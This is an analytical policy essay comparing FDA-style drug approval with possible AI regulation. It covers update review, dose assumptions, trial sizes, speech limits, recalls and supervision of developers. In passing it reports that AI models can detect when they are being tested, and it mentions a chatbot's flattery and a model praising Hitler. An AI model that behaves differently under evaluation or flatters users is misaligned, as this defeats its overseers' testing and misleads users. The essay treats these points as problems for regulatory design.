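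Drug regulators face a milder form of this problem. A company must get permission before making a major change to how it manufactures a drug, but can report minor changes afterwards. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can also approve a plan for future updates in advance. It is hard to tell which changes to an AI model are minor. As Bogen points out, a small tweak can considerably alter how safe a model is. Grok praised Hitler after a few sentences were restored to its instructions, while a much larger technical change might have no visible effect.

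A regulator could instead judge a change by its effects. Developers would rerun a fixed set of tests after each update, and a large enough shift in the results would trigger a new review. This would catch known problems such as flattery if the tests covered them, but it would do little about faults that nobody had thought to test for.

The AI Now Institute proposes examining particular uses. It thinks drug-style regulation best suits a finished application, such as a program for diagnosing skin cancer, where examiners can ask whether it works and is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the main approval to apply to the underlying model, since a fault in the model can spread to everything built on it.

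Which of them is right depends on the hazard. Someone has to test a hiring program on job applications, because its harm depends on how employers use it. But the ability to break into computers is in the underlying model, and requiring approval for each use won't stop criminals, because they won't ask for it.

### The missing dose

Dose-response assessment has no equivalent for a model's ability to write malware, since one successful attack may do all the damage. A regulator can't make that ability safe by setting a daily limit on use.

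For slower harms, the amount of use is something like a dose. Suppose researchers study people who talk to a chatbot for five hours a day and find that it leaves an extra 1 in 100 of them unable to cope without it. Suppose also that 100 million people use it for ten minutes a day, a thirtieth as much. If risk rises in proportion to use, an extra 1 in 3,000 of them, or about 33,000 people, will be harmed in the same way. If short use is harmless, none will. As with high-dose animal tests, the study of heavy users can't show which assumption is right.

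Regulators of chemicals and radiation have argued over this choice for decades. Bogen describes how American radiation rules long assumed that even the smallest dose adds some risk of cancer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to drop the assumption in 2021, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider it, in an effort to expand nuclear power. Bogen says no new evidence prompted the order. Her example shows that a government can loosen a safety rule by changing a default assumption, without openly deciding to accept more risk.

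AI testers make similar assumptions when they choose how many attempts an attacker gets or how much computing power to allow. A regulator could require them to state these choices before they see the results, as the Red Book recommended for chemicals.

### No tested library of similar cases

Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for generations. They know how to detect it, how often it occurs and what it does to patients. People who examine a new drug know most of the harms to check for. They can also compare the drug with similar molecules, though the EPA's record of predicting health hazards from a chemical's structure shows that such comparisons can miss a lot.

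AI examiners have much less to go on. According to Carpenter and Ezell, experts can name some harms but have no sound way to estimate their probability, and other harms may not have occurred to anyone. Examiners may also assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened, an error Carpenter and Ezell call the Lucretius problem. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none included a large enough fall in house prices. Testers who try to provoke an AI model into misbehaving also depend on the dangers they can imagine.

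Kapczynski's history partly answers this objection. Regulators required drug tests before there was a complete science of drug safety, and the tests helped create that science. On this view, the lack of comparable data about AI is a reason to make companies produce it. A shared record of tests and incidents would let a regulator check whether a test score predicts harm.

Learning from reports of harm works best when the harm is common enough to count. A thousand reports of bad medical advice can improve the next test for it. Nobody can learn the rate of catastrophes this way. A model that resembles ten safe ones may also still have a new ability that makes it dangerous.

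### A subject that can react to the test

Unlike a molecule, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, so even an honest and careful examination may be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

Drug trials do have to deal with people who react to being studied. Patients often feel better because they believe they are receiving treatment, so researchers give some of them a placebo and don't reveal who got which. The nearest equivalent for AI is to make a test look like ordinary use, as OpenAI does when it replays real conversations. But patients can know they are in a trial as long as they don't know which treatment they got, whereas AI testers have to hide the test itself from a model that may be getting better at detecting it.

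Professional licensing may be a better comparison than drug approval. In August 2026, the FDA published a paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which proposes testing their competence much as medicine tests clinicians. Medical students know when they are taking an exam, and a good mark doesn't prove that they will be careful at work. Hospitals therefore supervise new doctors before letting them work alone, and regulators can withdraw a licence. An AI model could likewise start with limited permissions and gain more as evidence from real work came in. The comparison fails on scale, because copies of a faulty model can make the same mistake in thousands of hospitals at once, whereas a bad doctor treats one patient at a time.

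### Hazards before sale

An AI model can do harm before it is released, whereas an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf endangers hardly anyone. Requiring approval only when a model goes on sale may therefore be too late.

American drug law partly addresses this problem by requiring a company to get clearance before it first gives an experimental drug to people, long before it applies to sell the drug. AI law could require a similar check before a developer begins a large training run, connects a new model to the internet or uses it widely inside the company. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers notify a regulator before large training runs, and Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for them.

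American bills differ on how early they would apply. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would extend to development and internal use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. Sponsors introduced that bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it apparently wouldn't have covered the breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

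### Harm to people who never use the product

Patients usually bear most of the risk of the drugs they take, and they can read the warnings, ask a doctor and decline. The AI Now Institute points out that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on other people, who may not know about it and can't refuse. Better labelling would help an employer who buys a hiring program but do little for the applicants it ranks. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have chosen to use AI.

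Chemicals are a better comparison here, because factories and waste sites also endanger people who didn't buy the product. When the EPA reviews a chemical, it considers workers and neighbours as well as customers. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to identify people other than customers whom a product might affect, and to test for harm to them.

Drug regulators also get help from doctors and insurers that AI regulators would lack. Doctors have a duty to act in their patients' interests, and insurers can refuse to pay for a treatment they consider useless. The AI Now Institute describes both groups as a second line of defence when a regulator has been too lenient. A company that buys a hiring program has no comparable duty to the applicants, and most people use a chatbot without consulting anyone.

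### No agreed measure of benefit

Before a trial begins, a drug company and the FDA agree on what the drug should achieve, such as lower blood pressure. Makers of general-purpose models rarely promise anything so specific. The AI Now Institute argues that policymakers have paid too much attention to AI's harms and too little to whether it works. Without evidence of a model's benefits, nobody can judge whether its risks are worth taking.

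This is a serious problem for Hinton's standard. To show that a model does more good than harm, a company would have to weigh homework help, medical advice and faster programming against fraud and lost jobs. People disagree about how to value each of these, so a regulator who combined them into one number would be making a political decision.

A regulator could avoid adding up all of a model's benefits and harms by approving it for particular purposes, or by asking only whether it is worse than the model it replaces, which would be far easier to measure. Neither approach would determine whether AI benefits the world overall, but drug regulators don't have to answer that question about medicine either.

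For some effects, AI companies could gather stronger evidence than drug companies can. Suppose that a serious mental health crisis affects 1 in 10,000 people a year without a certain chatbot and 2 in 10,000 with it. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence, a randomised trial needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 235{,}000$$

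people in each group. That is far beyond an ordinary drug trial, which may enrol 3,000, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could manage it. The company would still have to learn what happened to those people after they closed the app. The trial would also amount to releasing the product to a quarter of a million people, so it is suitable only for harms that the public could tolerate on that scale.

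### Limits on regulating speech

Unlike a solvent, a chatbot produces text, and in the United States the First Amendment restricts the government's power to decide what people may publish or read. The AI Now Institute compares a developer's choice of which prompts to block with a social network's choice of which posts to remove. If courts treat the two alike, they could strike down rules about what text a model may produce. A requirement for approval before release would be especially vulnerable, because American courts are most suspicious of rules that require permission before speech.

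The objection applies more to a test of whether a model's political answers are "safe" than to a test of what the model can do, such as break into a network. A government could use a test of opinions to punish views it dislikes. Disclosure rules may also survive a court challenge more easily than bans, because American courts have been fairly tolerant of laws that make companies publish factual and uncontroversial information about their services. This is one reason to expect American states to prefer a data duty.

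American courts could also limit an AI regulator for reasons unrelated to speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress would therefore have to spell out a new agency's powers, even though the technology may change faster than Congress can amend the law.

### How quickly companies can replace or correct a model

Alan al-Qareh, an AI analyst, argues in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* that drug-style approval is too slow for AI, because a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while an AI model is out of date within six months. Only the largest companies could afford the process, he says, and their models would be obsolete by the time they were released. He proposes requiring companies to insure themselves against the damage their models cause, which would give insurers a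 reason to check the models.

Much of the ten years it takes to develop a drug is spent finding it and watching for slow effects in patients, so that figure is the wrong comparison for an AI review. Testers can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon. Still, al-Qareh is right that an AI review would have to be short. If a model stays competitive for six months, a three-month review uses up half of that time. The cost to start-ups is a weaker objection when the rules cover only the largest developers. Insurance also has limits, because no insurer could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

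Rapid replacement also makes slow harms harder to trace. A drug's first serious safety problem typically took 4.2 years to emerge. A company that replaced its model every six months would go through about eight models in that time. Researchers could not attribute users' gradual loss of skill or independence to any one model, so they would have to follow users across many releases.

However, a company can correct a model on its own servers much faster than a drug company can recover pills it has already sold. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, once it had decided to act. Merck sold Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it. Fast correction weakens the case for long reviews of hosted models, at least where the harm is noticeable and reversible.

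The AI Now Institute thinks AI would be harder to recall than drugs. An AI product may combine parts from several companies, and investigators can struggle to find out which part caused the harm or where else that part is used. Open weights are the hardest case because nobody can recall them once they are published. A regulator could therefore demand much more evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model through its own website.

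### Regulating developers instead of models

Many of these difficulties come from treating each model as a separate product. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop the most advanced models, rather than the individual models. A regulator would check whether a company has competent testers, secure computers, honest records and managers who act on warnings. These requirements would also cover internal models and later updates, so the regulator would not have to decide when a change creates a new product.

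SB 53 already places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act would also vary its requirements by size.

Banking offers a model for this kind of supervision. Regulators inspect banks continuously rather than approving each loan. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators receive hundreds or thousands of measurements from each institution every quarter. But no government supervises AI developers nearly as closely.

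In 2025 Microsoft published case studies of testing in eight fields, including drugs, aviation, nuclear power, finance and cybersecurity. The amount of checking required before use varies by field. An airliner needs certification before it carries passengers, while software companies routinely fix security flaws after release. An AI regulator could inspect companies regularly and require approval only for a few especially dangerous steps.

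Regulating companies has weaknesses too. A well-run developer can still produce a dangerous model by accident, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing incidents suggest. Rules that apply only above a certain revenue also don't cover a small company that builds a powerful model cheaply or removes the safeguards from a large company's open-weight model. In these cases, the regulator still needs a way to judge the model itself.

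### Learning before approving

Carpenter and Ezell think that governments could introduce approval for AI in stages, as they did for drugs. Under America's 1906 drug law, officials could inspect products and remove them from the market but had no general power to block new ones. They gained that power decades later, after several crises and along with better statistics and clinical trials. Officials could likewise learn from lighter AI rules which definitions work, which tests predict harm and how companies try to avoid the rules.

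In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) adds that governments may find AI rules easier to reverse than other regulations. If so, a mistaken rule would do less harm, and governments could experiment sooner. Countries could also learn from one another. Europe once had looser drug rules than America, but it moved towards the stricter system instead of drawing America into a race to the bottom.

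Drug regulation also shows how a duty to produce data can fail. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the research. An AI law that relies on studies done after release would need a penalty that companies care about, such as refusing to approve the next model or limiting sales of the current one.

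Bogen warns against waiting for better measurements when the harm is already plain. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that regulators of chemicals could always find a reason to refine their estimates before acting. Bogen thinks AI companies can similarly exploit the hard questions about their most advanced models to delay rules for simpler systems, such as hiring programs, that researchers already know how to test.

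Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by experience also has a drawback. Drug regulation improved after disasters that killed or injured thousands of people, but society could still respond. If the first clear evidence about an AI model is a catastrophe from which it is hard to recover, regulators will learn from it too late. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the most catastrophic risks may justify stricter rules before anyone has the evidence that drug regulators would expect.
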